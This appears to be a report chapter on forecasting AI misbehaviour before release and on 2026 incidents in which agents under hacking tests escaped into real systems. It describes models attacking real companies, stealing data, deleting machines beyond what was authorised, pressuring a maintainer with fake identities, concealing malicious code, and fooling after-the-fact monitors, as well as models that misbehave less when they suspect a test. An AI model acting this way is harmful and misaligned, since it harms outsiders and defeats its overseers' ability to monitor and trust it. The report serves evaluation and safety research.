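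Checking the forecast after release does not expose the grader's errors, because the same grader labels the replayed and the real conversations. If it wrongly flags translations as hateful in both, the forecast can match the rate measured after release and still be wrong about how often the model produces hateful content.

Whether a correctly flagged reply causes harm depends on what the user does with it. An invented search result is harmless if the user ignores it, but someone who chooses a medicine because of it may be badly hurt. About 200 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies contained deceptive claims about its tools. If one in 100 of those replies led to a harmful mistake, there would be 2 harms per 100,000 replies, but none of these studies measured how often such mistakes happen. OpenAI can also block some bad replies before the user sees them, so a rate for the model alone may overstate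 the danger.

Deployment Simulation tests the AI, not the human-AI system, so, like a silent trial, it cannot show whether people notice a mistake or come to trust the model too much.

The gap is smaller for agents, because their actions can do damage directly. In one case at OpenAI, an employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines. It couldn't find them, so it wiped the working files on three others. OpenAI says some unsaved work may have been lost.

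### What outsiders can check

OpenAI cannot publish its users' conversations, so nobody else can repeat its forecasts exactly. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Both researchers also worked on the main study, so the replication used new data but was not independent.

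They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the real rates. The conversations were old and simple, with at most two user messages in about two-thirds of them and only a single greeting in 3%. Even so, the forecasts were surprisingly good. For the three models in the main study, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the replay also correctly predicted which would misbehave less, compared with 50% by chance.

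Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the grader became much worse at judging whether a model was concealing its uncertainty.

The method worked badly for the behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting finished work. Its errors for these behaviours were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. This gap is serious because companies increasingly use these models as agents, and few public collections of agents' work exist.

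Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also appear in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and the two rankings put those 11 in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias.

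An independent group can therefore compare released models on ordinary chat, using any judge it likes, and ask questions if the ranking contradicts what a developer has published. It cannot measure the real rate of misbehaviour, and it can forecast behaviour before release only if the developer gives it early access.

### Has a forecast decided a release?

OpenAI says that Deployment Simulation has informed its release decisions. The clearest example is in the GPT-5.6 system card, where the replay predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% compared with GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI released the model after concluding that the absolute rate was low and that the model "meets our safety bar in this area".

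That decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI gives no number for its threshold. Readers cannot tell whether a rate of 0.1% would have been too high, or whether the company chose the threshold before it saw the forecast. No developer appears to have published a forecast rate above which it would hold back a model.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced tests of misaligned behaviour that could block a model even from internal use. These tests are closer to a harm threshold, but the company does not say what result would block the model.

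OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 before its release, but then changed the method so much that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future.

A useful threshold would have to allow for forecast error. Suppose a developer decides in advance to accept at most 10 harassing replies per 100,000. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, which is within that limit. But when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2, and an error of that size could put the real rate at 10.3, above the limit. The median error in the earlier study was a factor of 1.5. To allow for that, the forecast would have to be below 6.7, and even then about half of the errors in that study were larger. A developer could set a better margin from its own past errors, but only if it keeps its forecasting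 method stable enough to measure them.

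## Safety tests of AI agents that reached real systems, 2026

Developers test AI agents for dangerous abilities before release, and in 2026 several of these tests affected outsiders. Agents that were supposed to attack fictional companies broke into real ones. As in Uber's road tests, the people at risk had not agreed to take part.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a standard way to measure hacking ability. The agent has to find secret information, called the flag, on another machine in a simulated network. Testers switch off the filters that block hacking in the released product to see what the model can do without them. Switching off the filters is safe only if the agent cannot harm anything real.

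### Four incidents at Anthropic

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed and published a much longer assessment of the models' conduct.

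In all four, the prompt told the model, a version of Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the repository removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that were checking new packages. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
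- Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four separate runs it attacked the real one. In the worst of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.
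- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It also broke into an outsider's system and read one person's personal information.

The first search found six such runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But that average understates the risk under particular conditions. When Anthropic later simulated a realistic internet and gave Mythos 5 a task with no permitted solution, the model did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. That figure is probably higher than a normal test would produce, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had never combined an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

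### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

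In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

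AISI's follow-up report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), cites similar cases at two other companies. One happened at Meta during a test by an outside company. In the other, a Google model got into three outside systems.

### Four failures of assessment

| Failure | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False assumption about the operating context | Testers believed there was no internet access | Testers knew about the access but did not expect agents to use it against people | Both organisations say so |
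| Missing isolation checks | Nobody fully checked the routes to the internet beforehand | AISI used finer network controls in its other tests, but not in this one | Both organisations say so |
| Supervision that came too late | Staff found the incidents up to seven months afterwards | The activity began on 25 July, and security staff noticed it on 28 July | Both organisations say so |
| No harm listed for outsiders | Testers could easily see a fictional network as low-risk | AISI did not anticipate action against real people | Inference |

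The last row is an inference because neither organisation's account includes a list of hazards. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. AISI may therefore have considered harm to outsiders and thought it too unlikely to matter.

People neither approved the agents' actions beforehand nor effectively supervised them. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of seeing the alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. The remaining safeguard was a set of rules fixed in advance, which were incomplete. Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems the agent was allowed to attack, and AISI did not tell its agents to leave outsiders alone.

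Hazard analysis could have caught some of these problems. The STPA checklist covers stop commands that a controller gives too late or not at all. Using it might also have led someone to ask what an agent does when its task becomes impossible. To test this, Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run with a working way to quit, and the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. Similarly, in some runs of AISI's task, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

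### Was the harm unintentional?

The testers meant to measure risk, not to hurt anyone, so all of this harm was unintentional in the usual sense. The term is less apt when a model chooses the act. Mythos 5 didn't single out the security company whose database it entered, but it did target a particular person with its deception in AISI's test.

Anthropic at first called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). There is a good case for this, since working isolation would have prevented all four incidents, however badly the models behaved. The models had also received false information about the internet and an instruction to break into something. In replays, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and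 an explicit note that access was prohibited stopped Opus 4.7 completely. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, describes OpenAI's incident as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's.

In September Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation. It said that what the models had written was not enough to support such strong claims about what they believed. It now judged the conduct misaligned, meaning that the models had not acted as their developer intended. In particular, they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

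The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the output likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in only 1% of its steps. In another test, researchers edited the record at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, to make the internet look more real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as often as without the edit.

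AISI's replays support the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code, with another model simulating the internet. They added up to 16 statements to its notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 statements, the model still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers asked it separately, though, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

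None of this proves that the model knowingly deceived itself or anyone else. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that it doubted what it wrote. For an assessor, it is enough to know that the model will act against outsiders even when the evidence shows it should stop, whatever it believes.

Engineering failures explain how the agents could reach outsiders, but much of what they did there came from a fault in the model. Treating the incidents only as engineering accidents would leave that fault in the product. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where people do not ask Claude to carry out cyberattacks and other safeguards are active. However, when Anthropic simulated ordinary software and data work that Mythos 5 could not finish without crossing a boundary, the model tried to cross it in 59% of runs.

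The fault in the model also came partly from a human decision. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of working around a block, and another version without them. Staff found the version without these tasks more usable, and its safety results were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Nobody intended the harm, but the people who weighed safety against convenience underestimated the risk. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

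### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. It has since added monitors that halt a run when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and has set requirements for outside partners. It has also expanded its training on when to stop and added impossible tasks to its pre-release tests.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews runs afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Human or automated supervisors that rely on an agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistakes.

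AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is introducing finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task can be solved by permitted means. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. That is the right standard, because these tests exist to find out how models behave. Both organisations arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to examine their incidents.

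A reminder in the prompt can lose much of its effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic told it to stay within its task immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier. The original run lasted 1,881 actions, so one sentence at the start might have had little effect.

### Newer models on replay

Anthropic and AISI each built simulated exercises to compare models. These are some of the results for Claude:

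| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, and the two newer models did much better. The percentages depend heavily on the test. Anthropic counted any severely harmful act, including the use of a fake identity, whereas AISI's column covers only the last stage of an attack.

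The improvement also varied between incidents. When Anthropic replayed single decisions from the original incidents, Opus 5 always held back at the decision from Mythos 5's run, but almost never at the one from the internal research model's run.

A fall in attacks during tests is good news only if the models would also attack less outside them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Suppose a hypothetical model attacks in 60% of runs when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, it will attack in 58.8% of all runs. If a later version suspects a test in 98% of runs, it will attack in only 1.2%, even though it is just as likely to attack when it does not suspect one.

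Models can also act harmfully more often when they suspect that their surroundings are fake. In Anthropic's exercise, every model that did something severely harmful had first written, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but wrote in 89% of them that its tools were returning invented results, so it may behave differently on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still want testers to take such attacks seriously, because models have also described real systems as simulated.

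Anthropic suspects that better training explains much of the improvement. It took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and gave it more of the tasks that teach a model when to stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, this copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is better evidence than a comparison between generations, because both versions started from the same copy. But the scoring also took place in simulations, so some of the difference could be because the retrained version was more aware of being tested. AISI says it can't confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment.

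A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's runs, but the main reason it gave for not completing an attack was practical obstacles. A more capable model might overcome them, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to deliver malicious code in 7% of runs. Opus 5.5 also scored zero, in 300 runs, and mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. By the rule of three, zero attempts in 300 runs supports a rate below 1 in 100, or below 3 in 100 if the three runs of each scenario were not independent. Both limits apply only to situations like these, which the model may recognise as tests.
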